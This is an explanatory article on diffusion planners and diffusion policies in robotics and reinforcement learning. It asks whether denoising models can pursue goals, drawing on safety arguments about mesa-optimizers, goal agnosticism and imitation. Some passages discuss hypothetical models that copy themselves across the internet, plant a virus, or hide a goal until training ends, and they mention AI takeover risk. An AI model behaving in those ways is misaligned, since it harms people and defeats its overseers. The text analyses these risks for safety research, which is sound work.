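# Diffusion planners in robotics and reinforcement learning, and the claim that denoising is not agency

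## How denoising can produce a robot's actions

A diffusion model is a neural network system that makes images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Since about 2022, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have used the same procedure to produce movement, such as a route through a maze or the next few motions of a robot arm. Some writers on AI safety hold that a model trained only to remove noise has no goals and makes no decisions. These systems cast some doubt on that view. Whether a system built on such a network can be pursuing a goal depends partly on how the system works and partly on what one means by pursuing a goal.

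### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns to act well, as measured by a reward. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the standard terms. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the position of a cup on the table. An *action* is what the controller does next, such as sending a command to a motor. The *dynamics* determine, possibly with some randomness, which state follows. A *reward* is a number that depends on the state and the action, written $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the designer uses it to specify what the system should achieve. A *policy* is a rule for acting, formally a probability distribution over actions given the current state.

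Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The *return* is the total reward along the trajectory, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods also train a *critic*, a second function that estimates the return of a state, an action or a whole plan.

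*Planning* means working out a sequence of actions in advance and choosing it for where it leads, whereas a policy can act by reflex, without forecasting what comes next. If the dynamics are known, planning is a well-defined search for the actions with the highest total reward. In practice the dynamics are unknown, so the usual approach is to train a network to predict them and then run a search routine on its predictions. This often fails because a strong search routine finds the places where the network's errors make a plan look better than it is. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) write in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that the resulting plans look "more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". Their diffusion planner was an attempt to avoid this problem by merging the model and the search.

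A robot can learn from recorded data through offline reinforcement learning or behaviour cloning. Ordinary reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, which is expensive on a robot and dangerous in a car or a hospital. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead uses a fixed dataset that some other policy, perhaps an unknown one, has already collected, with no further contact with the environment. The aim is still the highest return, so the learned policy may have to do better than whatever produced the data. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way of imitating demonstrations, uses no reward. A person shows the robot what to do, and a network learns to map observations to the demonstrator's actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a supervised regression task. If the cloned policy puts a cup on a shelf, it does so because the demonstrators did, not because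 it was trained to maximise a score.

### Training a network to remove noise

The modern recipe for diffusion comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to images. It begins by destroying data. Take a training image $x_0$, shrink its pixel values slightly, add a little Gaussian noise, and repeat, in their experiments 1,000 times. No learning happens in this part. Because Gaussian noise adds up in a simple way, there is also a shortcut straight to the image after $k$ rounds:

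$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a draw of standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a number set in advance for each $k$, falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ grows. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, less than one per cent of the original image's strength remains at the last round.

Next comes the *denoiser*, the neural network that learns to undo the damage. Each training step goes as follows. Pick an image from the dataset, pick a noise level $k$ at random, draw some noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two with the formula above. Feed the mixture and the value of $k$ to the network, which outputs a guess at the noise. Then adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the guess:

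$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,k,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

That is the whole training objective. It contains no reward and no term for anything that happens after the guess.

Dieleman points out in *Perspectives on diffusion* that guessing the noise in an image is equivalent to guessing the clean image, since subtracting the noise leaves the clean image. To guess well, the network has to learn what clean data look like. When the noise is light, the network mostly makes small corrections, but when it is heavy, thousands of different images could fit the same noisy input. The guess with the smallest squared error is then the average of those images, which is blurry. This is why generation takes many small steps instead of one large one.

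To generate a new image, start from pure noise and run the process backwards. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise in the current canvas, the sampler subtracts a small fraction of that prediction and scales the result up slightly, and then it adds some fresh noise:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)\right) + \sigma_k z$$

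In this formula, $\alpha_k$ measures how much of the signal round $k$ of the noising kept, $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. The last step adds no noise. Different starting noise gives different images, and if training went well, the images roughly follow the dataset's distribution. Flipping the sign of the predicted noise gives, up to scale, the direction in which the noisy data become more probable, so removing noise also means moving towards more probable data. This is probability under the training data, and reward does not affect it.

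*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced *flow matching*, which trains a network by squared error to output a velocity that carries a noise sample to a data sample. Generation follows that velocity. Diffusion's curved paths are a special case of flow matching, but the straight paths that Lipman and colleagues prefer allow faster sampling.

### From noise to movement

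Janner and colleagues applied this recipe to trajectories instead of images. Their system, Diffuser, represents a plan as a two-dimensional array with one column for each moment in the world. The top part of a column holds the state at that moment, and the bottom part holds the action. Trained with the loss above on recorded trajectories, the denoiser learns a *trajectory prior*, a distribution over the courses of events in its dataset, before anyone imposes a goal or a reward.

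Two kinds of time are easy to confuse here. World time, counted by $t$, is the time in which the robot moves. Denoising time, counted by $k$, passes while the robot's next move is still undecided. When denoising starts, every column of the array is noise, including the column for the first moment. Each denoising step then revises all the columns at once. If a planner uses 20 denoising steps per plan and makes a new plan at each of 100 world steps, the denoiser runs 2,000 times while the robot moves 100 times.

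Janner and colleagues gave up planning in chronological order because the right first move often depends on where one wants to be at the end. A model that predicts physics can work forward through time, because the present follows from the past.

A *diffusion planner* generates a whole future trajectory by denoising and then acts on it. For example, a dot might start in the lower left corner of a maze with the exit in the upper right, and the dataset might hold many recorded wanderings through the same maze. The planner fixes the first column of the array at the dot's position and the last column at the exit, fills the columns between with noise, and denoises them. The random positions gradually settle into a path along the corridors from the dot to the exit. Diffuser can also use a separate network to push the denoising towards high reward. Some later planners generate only the states and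 use a further network to work out which action leads from one to the next. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines diffusion planning to include both kinds.

A *diffusion policy* takes in what the robot observes now and denoises only the next short run of actions, without generating future states. In one of Chi and colleagues' test tasks, a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position. At one point the tip of the arm can go round the block on the left or the right, and either works. A network that gave the average of the two routes as its single answer would send the arm straight into the block. Denoising avoids this because different starting noise can lead to different routes. Chi and colleagues found that their policy used both routes but kept to one within any given run.

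The policy runs faster because it doesn't predict future states. Chi and colleagues trained theirs with 100 denoising steps, but a faster sampling method let them use only 10 on real robots, which took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. Lu and colleagues also use the term "diffusion policy" for systems that output a single action and are trained with a mix of imitation and reinforcement learning, so a policy with that name may or may not have been trained with a reward.

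Both families replan as they act, because a block can slip or a motor can undershoot and leave the plan out of date. This is the standard remedy in control engineering, called *receding-horizon control*. The robot plans some way ahead, executes only the first part, observes the result, and plans again from there. Diffuser executes only one action before discarding the rest of the plan. The policy of Chi and colleagues predicts a run of actions, carries out a fixed number of them, and then denoises a new run from fresh observations. Executing more of each run makes the motion smoother but delays the robot's reaction to anything unexpected.

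The denoiser is one component in a loop that also contains sensors, motors, a rule for when to replan and sometimes a goal state or a critic. From outside, the loop can look purposeful because the robot may well take another route if an obstacle blocks its path.

### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Whether a system that looks purposeful counts as goal-directed depends on the definition. Researchers have used two, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call the behavioural and mechanistic approaches in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

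In the behavioural sense, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its actions is to suppose that it pursues some outcome. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number, using the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Someone who assumes nothing about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one half. Someone who supposes that it wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can predict it better. The measure is the improvement in the average log probability, and it depends only on what the mouse does, not on what goes on inside it. It is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, 0.19 for one that does so four times in five, and zero for one that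 moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula detects that the pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

In the mechanistic sense, a system is goal-directed if it contains an internal process that represents an outcome and selects actions because they lead to it. The clearest case is the *optimizer*, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within it. Their standard contrast is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the definition was deliberately mechanistic. It may also be too narrow, and he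 and his coauthors acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

The term *mesa-optimizer*, which recurs in arguments about denoisers, comes from the same paper. Training is an optimizer because it searches possible network weights for ones with a low loss. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, with its own internal search and objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which by watching it until a maze has a blue door.

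Both senses have problems. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that watching behaviour does not settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes for a particular piece of cheese might want any cheese, or just something yellow. Looking inside is hard because one goal can be implemented in many ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but did no better than chance. From this and other problems, they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

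That conclusion seems too strong for the experiment. The networks were toy classifiers, and raw weights are an unpromising place to look. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examined a language model's internal activity while the model steered through a grid towards a target square (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). From that activity they recovered a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. This does not show that the model uses the map to choose its moves, but it does suggest that evidence can bear on the mechanistic question either way.

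For a diffusion planner, the behavioural question is about the whole loop, including any goal or critic its builders attached, while the question about mesa-optimizers is only about the denoiser's weights. A programmer who writes code to generate fifty plans and keep the best has built an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the search is in that code. The denoiser would be a mesa-optimizer only if training on the noise-prediction loss had produced a search inside the network.

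## The case that a denoising model has no goals

Most people who think that a denoising model has no goals think the same of models trained to predict or reproduce data in general, and their usual example is the language model. They argue that intelligent agents are dangerous, so it is better to aim for something intelligent that is not an agent. The forum post *language models are not inherently safe* summarizes the argument this way before questioning it.

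The view that a denoising model has no goals combines three claims, and one could be true while the others are false. The *objective claim* is that training on denoising error gives a model no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The *sampling claim* is that drawing samples from a learned distribution is not optimization. The *architecture claim* is that refining a whole output in parallel is not sequential decision-making, and so is not agency. Nearly all published arguments concern the objective claim.

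### What the loss rewards

In 2022 a writer on an online AI safety forum argued that ordinary generative training, including that of diffusion image models such as DALL-E 2, stays safe even at superhuman intelligence. His first premise is that the model is trained to match the distribution of the data, so it learns to produce things like those in its training set. His second is that nothing beyond the current episode (a single task, such as completing one document) affects the loss.

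He asks the reader to imagine a text model with human-level understanding that is writing code. The model understands that inserting a routine to copy itself across the internet would help it predict text better in future, and that inserting a virus to attack the control systems for pesticides would increase the number of insects. Neither fact should affect its behaviour, because neither action would lower the loss on the current document. He infers that such a model will not seek resources or protect itself from alteration in the way safety researchers expect agents with long-term aims to do.

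A model might still learn a hidden objective of its own, which is known as the mesa-optimizer problem. The writer thinks this is implausible because a model that waited for training to end before pursuing some other aim would need a way to tell whether training was over. That mechanism would have to survive every update to the weights without helping to reduce the loss, and he calls gradient descent, which makes those updates, "a shredder" for such complicated structures.

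A denoiser fits these premises well. In each training episode, it makes one guess at the noise in one corrupted sample, and nothing acts on the guess. This is true even of a planner trained on recorded trajectories, because its plans aren't executed during training.

But the premise about episodes does not rule out goals. The writer himself counts AlphaGo as episodic, and it played to win. Short episodes only limit how far ahead a goal reaches, so the case for having no goals at all rests on the training target being the data. Here he relies on the fact that web text almost never contains anything dangerous in itself. But a recording of a robot stacking boxes already contains purposeful behaviour, and a model that reproduces it faithfully will look purposeful too.

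A commenter who accepted the main point asked what the writer would tell robotics teams already using diffusion for planning. The commenter feared that a very strong diffusion planner could trace consequences back from much further in the future, and might then pursue a goal other than the intended one in new situations. The commenter granted that the training objective does not specifically encourage this, but argued that a denoiser has to give stable answers under noise from every direction, whereas a next-word model only has to get the next word right. The writer replied that he had never heard of diffusion for planning and asked for a reference. He added that the objective of a text diffusion model is still only to reproduce its training distribution, over an episode of one short text.

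The commenter's reason for expecting denoisers to look further ahead is an untested guess. The reply doesn't answer the commenter's question, though, which was about robots. Diffuser appeared the same year.

### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby gives a more exact version of the objective claim in *FAQ*, a question-and-answer post about what he calls *goal agnosticism*. A goal-agnostic system must meet two conditions. First, a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimizer whose preferences about the outside world resist correction. By negligible he means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. Second, it must be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and its best description must be an agent that values only the correct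 mapping of inputs to outputs.

Porby uses an imagined machine with a switch to explain why he needs both conditions. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst outcome it can. The machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch, but it is still dangerous. Porby treats a language model's prompt as a switch too, with something like $10^{500}$ positions, of which perhaps one gives the malicious machine.

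He expects training to produce this property because it penalizes prediction errors. Suppose a model learns to predict one player of ordinary chess and one player of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If the preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training reduces the effect. The model therefore has to apply each preference only under the condition that calls for it. As the training data expands to include other games, players of every strength, ordinary human writing, physics logs and arbitrary computer programs, the preferences common to all of them shrink to practically nothing.

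So the argument depends on variety in the training data. porby concedes that a model trained to predict one particular human perfectly would not be goal-agnostic, because humans have preferences about the world and the model would share them. Robot datasets are often narrow too. Aimless wanderings through a maze have no common destination for a denoiser to learn, but demonstrations of people pushing a T-shaped block to the same mark do, so porby's argument doesn't show that a denoiser trained only on those demonstrations would be goal-agnostic.

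He also considers whether a model might come to want accurate predictions, and so act to make later predictions easier. A language model could do this only by distorting an early prediction. The loss penalises the distortion at once, and he argues that no signal from later in the text makes up for it. A reward for the total number of correct predictions over a whole episode would be different, because losing a little accuracy early could raise the total. By the same reasoning, training does not reward a denoiser for a slightly wrong guess that would make the next denoising step easier. It grades each guess separately, on a noisy input made from the dataset rather than from the network's own earlier guesses.

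These arguments concern the predictor, and porby does not extend them to what people build from it. He says that a character played by a goal-agnostic model can have goals, and that applying strong optimization to the character would probably end badly. In replies to readers, he also conceded that adding even trivial machinery to a goal-agnostic model may or may not leave the whole system goal-agnostic. He was willing to call a thermostat goal-agnostic, but not one set to 72 degrees. By that standard, a maze planner with the exit already written into its last column is not goal-agnostic. He says he has no proof that the argument holds up in practice, but he is about 90 per cent confident that things will turn out roughly as he expects.

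### A definition of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a powerful AI designed not to be an agent. Their *Scientist AI* would generate theories to explain what it observes and estimate the probability of answers to questions. Their argument that it would not be an agent requires a definition of an agent.

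They name three ingredients, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are what a system can do in the world. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A system is *goal-directed* if it prefers one outcome in the world to another when nothing else separates them, and they describe such a preference as breaking a symmetry. They claim that loss of control to an AI requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

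They consider a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say a classifier trained by log likelihood, a standard way of fitting a model to observations, is not goal-directed, but would be if its designer arbitrarily gave one class twice the weight of another. They also exclude a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text, though developers typically make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions and human feedback.

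Like the language model, a bare denoiser has no goals under this definition. Its loss is a bound on the log likelihood of the data, reweighted only across noise levels, so it favours no outcome in the world. It is harder to make this case for a planner steered towards reward. Motors carry out its plans, which gives it affordances, and the reward term breaks the symmetry between outcomes, as the definition describes.

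Bengio and colleagues also explain how someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has other software carry out the answer, and feeds the resulting observations back in. This is very close to receding-horizon control with a diffusion planner, except that a question-answering system replaces the denoiser. If the loop turns the question-answering system into an agent, it is hard to see why it wouldn't turn the denoiser into at least a weak one.

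*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper on the proposal, offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly reward that pattern. As in the earlier work, the guarantee covers only agency that arises within the predictor and does not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. The proof also depends on how the training data represent claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data record that a company said its product is safe, and the predictor has to judge separately whether it is. A robot denoiser instead learns to produce the recorded trajectories themselves, so the proof does not apply to it.

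In a comment on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D objected that the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. One could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, then turn it into a chess-playing agent just by labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without changing the model. We therefore learn very little from the fact that a system looks non-agentic from some perspective.

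This is a good objection to any test that depends on what people call the outputs, but it is less damaging to a test based on training. A network that grades moves by quality has already learned what tends to win, which is why relabelling its outputs produces a strong player. A network that had learned only how often people play each move would, after relabelling, play like the people in its data. A robot's denoiser needs no relabelling because its outputs are motor commands or positions from the start, so what matters is what it learned from the data.

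Another commenter defended the proposal by describing a spectrum. At one end is a system trained over years on a company's stock price. This training selects for being effective in the world, so a competent system trained this way is almost certainly a powerful agent. At the other end is a system whose loss depends only on its outputs and not on anything they cause, so training doesn't select for that effectiveness. Raymond D agreed that the spectrum is real but thought agency would arise anyway, because a system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how they achieve their goals. This is more or less the premise of offline reinforcement learning. Both points seem right about diffusion planners. Their loss depends only on their outputs, which puts it at the safe end of the spectrum, but their data often record an agent pursuing a goal.

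### Imitation

The most detailed defence of learning from such data is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Because training pushes an imitator towards accuracy, they put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts catastrophe.

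Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of the rest. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. On this view, a subroutine that makes those decisions has the goal of accurate prediction, and the best way to achieve most goals is to take control of the world first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would need a model of what its decisions affect. The simpler model includes only their effects on the computation up to the moment it produces an output, while a more complicated one adds their effects on a physical computer and, through it, the planet. Both models fit everything the subroutine has experienced, and nothing after the output matters to its goal, so it should adopt the simpler model and never treat the planet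 as something it can act on.

This reply works for a denoiser trained offline. It would be weaker for a robot system that kept learning from the results of its own plans, because those results would be evidence that its outputs do change its later inputs.

Formal work supports the optimism, but it covers only a special kind of imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Their imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each action, and with the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. These requests rapidly become rarer. Ordinary behaviour cloning, including diffusion policies trained in the usual way, has no mechanism for asking for help.

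Imitation may also be safe partly because it is limited. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits it with many of the safety benefits of prediction, but finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalise beyond the capability of the people it copies. Researchers who add a reward to a diffusion planner are often trying to get past this limit.

Bengio and colleagues are much less comfortable with imitation. They argue that humans are agents, and not always kind ones, so a model that imitates humans may take on their goals, including self-preservation. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that a language model trained on human text is not goal-directed. Both claims can hold only if the model itself has no preferences but its behaviour can still serve a goal, the same distinction porby draws between a predictor and the characters it plays.

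If that is right, the imitation argument does not support the claim that a denoiser has no goals in the behavioural sense, because a perfect imitation of someone making coffee is, from outside, an attempt to make coffee. The argument does support, fairly well, the claim that the denoiser's goals will be ordinary ones.

### Sampling and maximising

The sampling claim usually appears as a short remark in arguments about training. Porby, for example, discusses a model trained to copy a predictor that is playing strong chess. He says he would not expect the model to become a strange chess-maximiser because "it's imitating, not maximizing".

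Suppose one recorded trajectory in a thousand takes a dangerous shortcut, and the shortcut earns the highest reward. A system that searches for the highest reward will take the shortcut almost every time, while one that samples accurately from the recordings will take it about once in a thousand runs, because reward doesn't affect how often it is sampled. Porby makes a similar point about a simulated two-legged body learning to move. An optimizer rewarded only for locomotion might find a bug in the simulator and launch the body sideways at Mach 7. If the reward also favours movements that look human, the result should be far more recognisable.

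Most useful systems, however, sample under a condition, such as "ends at the exit" or "earns a high reward". If someone asks the accurate sampler in the example for only the trajectories with the highest reward, it takes the shortcut every time. Porby concedes that a strong predictor will bring doom if it is conditioned to predict only sequences that bring doom. His defence is to choose other conditions. This is sensible, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether sampling under a demanding condition is itself a form of optimization.

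### Refining everything at once

Explicit defences of the architecture claim are hard to find, so what follows is a reconstruction. An agent in the textbook sense acts, observes the result and acts again, and each choice rules out some later options. On this view, a denoiser never chooses while it generates, because it receives no observations between steps and no part of its output is a decision that constrains later parts.

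Recent writing on diffusion language models, which generate text by denoising, does not discuss this idea. *dLLM*, an overview of the field, lists parallel generation and the ability to fill in gaps as strengths, and says the models excel in structured and long-horizon settings. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo note the lack of safety research on the architecture and offer what they describe as the first analysis, which concerns attackers and defenders. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, by Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, finds that the choice between diffusion and word-by-word sampling plays a central role in safety, but it studies how models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to bypass those refusals. None of this work is evidence for or against the models having goals.

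The claim looks weak. According to Bengio and colleagues, a chess network that proposes a move instantly can still be planning implicitly, without step-by-step search. If a single pass through a network can count as planning, it is unclear why many passes over the whole output should not. A robot that runs a denoiser also makes decisions in sequence, because it acts, observes and denoises again.

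### What would refute each claim

The objective claim would fail if a denoiser trained on denoising error alone, with no reward, critic or goal attached, favoured some outcome independently of its training data. The evidence would be more telling if the denoiser produced one outcome more often than its data predicted, and continued to do so when an experimenter blocked the usual route and it had to reach that outcome through different actions. A slight excess alone would not be enough, because every trained network copies its data imperfectly. The dataset should contain many conflicting goals, because a single-task dataset could have supplied the goal itself.

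The sampling claim would fail if conditioned samples behaved like search results. If tightening the condition produced more and more plans that exploit errors in the scoring function, as search routines do, it would be hard to maintain that the sampler optimizes nothing.

The architecture claim would be false if even one system refined its whole plan in parallel and still chose its first move because of where it leads. An experimenter could test for this by changing only the distant goal, in situations the training data do not cover, and checking whether the first move changes to suit the new goal. Running the same test on a step-by-step model trained on the same data would show whether refining in parallel makes a difference.

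## The case that diffusion planners pursue goals

Diffuser is the clearest counterexample to the view that denoising is not agency, because it is trained with the ordinary denoising loss and still plans towards whatever reward or destination its user specifies. Janner and colleagues kept reward out of the denoiser so that they could use one network for many tasks, including tasks not seen in training. The user supplies the reward or goal only when the planner runs.

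### Planning for reward

To plan with the denoiser's trajectory prior, $p_\theta(\tau)$, Janner and colleagues multiply it by a function $h(\tau)$ that is large for the trajectories somebody wants:

$$\tilde p_\theta(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

A good plan must score well on both the prior and $h$. A path straight through a wall may reach the exit, but no recording contains anything like it, so it has almost no probability under the prior. Standing still is realistic but scores badly on $h$. The user can change the task by changing $h$, without changing the denoiser.

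When the aim is reward, $h(\tau)$ is the exponential of the total reward along the trajectory. Janner and colleagues derive this by giving each moment a yes-or-no label, which marks it as optimal with probability $e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$. They want trajectories in which every moment is labeled optimal, and multiplying the probabilities adds up the rewards in the exponent. If two trajectories are equally common in the recordings and one earns three more points of reward, weighting by $h(\tau)$ makes it about 20 times as likely as the other. Janner and colleagues call this a probabilistic analogue of trajectory optimization.

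Sampling exactly from the product is intractable, so Diffuser approximates it one denoising step at a time. Each step draws a slightly cleaner plan from a Gaussian distribution centred on the denoiser's estimate. If $h$ is smooth enough, multiplying the Gaussian by it roughly shifts the centre a little in the direction in which $h$ increases.

This technique comes from image generation, where Dhariwal and Nichol introduced it as *classifier guidance* in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). A separate classifier learns to recognise, say, a dog in a noisy picture, and at each denoising step its gradient nudges the picture towards "dog". This makes the images better but less varied, according to *Generative Models* (2026). In Diffuser, a critic replaces the classifier. It learns from the same recordings to predict the return of a noisy trajectory.

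The whole planning loop, as Janner and colleagues set it out, runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Fill every column of the plan with Gaussian noise.
3. Run the denoiser on the plan to get $\mu$, the centre of the distribution for the next, slightly cleaner plan.
4. Compute the gradient of the critic's predicted return at $\mu$, shift the centre along it, and draw the next plan: $\tau^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + \lambda\,\Sigma_k \nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma_k)$.
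5. Overwrite the first state in the plan with $s$, because a plan that starts somewhere else is useless.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the noise is gone, execute the first action, and go back to step 1.

In step 4, $J$ is the critic, $\Sigma_k$ is the variance of the noise at that step, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the critic influences the plan. Because this influence is multiplied by the variance, it is greatest early on, while the plan is still vague. With $\lambda$ at zero, the loop produces movement typical of the recordings. Changing the critic changes the goal of the plans, even with the same denoiser.

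Janner and colleagues also tried a faster version that adds some noise to the previous plan and denoises it again, instead of starting from scratch. On one simulated walking task, this let them cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss of performance. Part of the old plan also carries over into the new one, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by sticking to a plan.

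### Planning for a destination

Many tasks specify a destination but offer no useful reward along the way. For these, Diffuser fixes the two ends of the plan and fills in the middle. Janner and colleagues call this *inpainting*, after the image-editing technique for restoring a missing part of a picture. In the formula, $h$ is zero for every trajectory that misses the start or the goal. In the code, the planner overwrites the first and last columns with the correct values after every denoising step.

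This procedure uses no critic or reward. The denoiser gets a noisy array whose last column always holds the exit, and it removes noise as it did in training. Since the recordings never jump from one place to another, an array that looks like a recording and contains both endpoints must also contain a route between them.

The user does have to choose the plan's length. Janner and colleagues allowed 128 world steps in their smallest maze and 384 in their largest. Diffuser can handle different lengths because its network slides the same small filters along the plan, so the finished plan has as many columns as the noise it started from.

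### Why the whole plan comes at once

Janner and colleagues chose parallel refinement because they wanted to make decisions, although under the architecture claim it is a sign that a system makes none. When there is a goal, the distribution of the next state is $p(s_1 \mid s_0, s_T)$, which depends on the last state as well as the current one. They note that decision-making can be "anti-causal" in this sense. For example, someone who has to be at the station at nine decides when to get up by working back from nine.

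Suppose a maze forks immediately, and only the left corridor leads to the exit. A model that samples its path one position at a time, using only earlier positions, generates the first move before the end of the path. If that move is to the right, a reward at the exit can no longer correct it. In Diffuser, the exit is already in place while the first move is still noise, so the exit can still influence that move.

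The exit affects the rest of the plan gradually, because a single denoising step mostly makes each column consistent with the columns near it. The positions just before the exit move close to it, since no recording contains a leap. The positions before those then shift to fit, and so on back towards the start. Janner and colleagues describe this as local consistency driving global coherence. Reward works similarly in their derivation. The gradient changes each moment to raise that moment's own reward, and the denoiser then brings the earlier moments into line with the later ones.

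Parallel generation therefore allows a distant goal to shape the first step. At least for planners, this makes the architecture evidence for goal pursuit rather than against it, but Janner and colleagues overstate the point when they say that a planner can no longer predict states in order. A step-by-step model can take the goal as an input from the beginning, so that its first prediction depends on the goal. But it can't easily respond to an objective added after training. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diffusion Forcing* that ordinary next-step models cannot accept guidance over many steps because they must finish the earlier steps before they can sample the later ones.

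Chen and colleagues then built a model that falls between the two. Its predictions depend only on the past, as in a language model, but each moment in the sequence has its own noise level, so the near future can be almost clean while the distant future is still mostly noise. Guidance can also steer this model towards high reward. A planner can therefore work without full parallelism, as long as the early steps stay open to revision while the later ones take shape.

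### The maze experiments

The best early evidence on whether the goal shapes the route comes from Maze2D, a set of simulated mazes in which a planner has to move a dot to a target. The reward is 1 at the target and zero everywhere else, and reaching the target can take hundreds of steps, so methods that learn from reward get very little feedback.

The training data come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark collection for offline reinforcement learning. A program picked a random location in the maze, worked out a series of waypoints to it, steered the dot along them, and picked another location on arrival. *D4RL* describes the data as "undirected", which can mislead, because every stretch of the recordings shows competent travel towards some destination, even though the recordings have no shared destination.

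The data could have taught the denoiser how to get around the maze, but not to prefer the target used in the test. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes a reward based on distance to the target and reports that, in all three mazes, the recordings score slightly worse on average than a random policy. The dot also cannot see the walls. As *CHD* (2025) explains, the data contain only the dot's own states, so any knowledge of where the walls are must come from where the dot did and didn't go.

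Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the target, generated one plan, and followed it without replanning. They then repeated the test with a new random target in every episode, changing only the last column of the plan and not retraining the denoiser. They compared the planner with CQL and IQL, two standard offline reinforcement learning methods that learn a critic and choose one action at a time, and with MPPI, a conventional planner that tries many random variations on an action sequence and favours those with high reward. The table gives average scores for these tests and for a separate set of locomotion tasks. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

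| Method | Maze, one target | Maze, new target each episode | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 119.5 | 129.4 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 47.0 | 16.9 | 77.0 |
| CQL | 7.7 | not tested | 77.6 |
| MPPI | 16.2 | 21.5 | not tested |
| Behaviour cloning | not tested | not tested | 51.9 |

The middle column matters most for the question of goals, because if a dot reaches randomly placed targets, its route must depend on the target. IQL, the strongest competing method with a single target, fell to 16.9 when the target varied, even though Janner and colleagues had rebuilt it to take the target as an input and retrained it on targets drawn from the recordings. MPPI used the true physics of the maze and still did badly, so an accurate simulator does not make the task easy.

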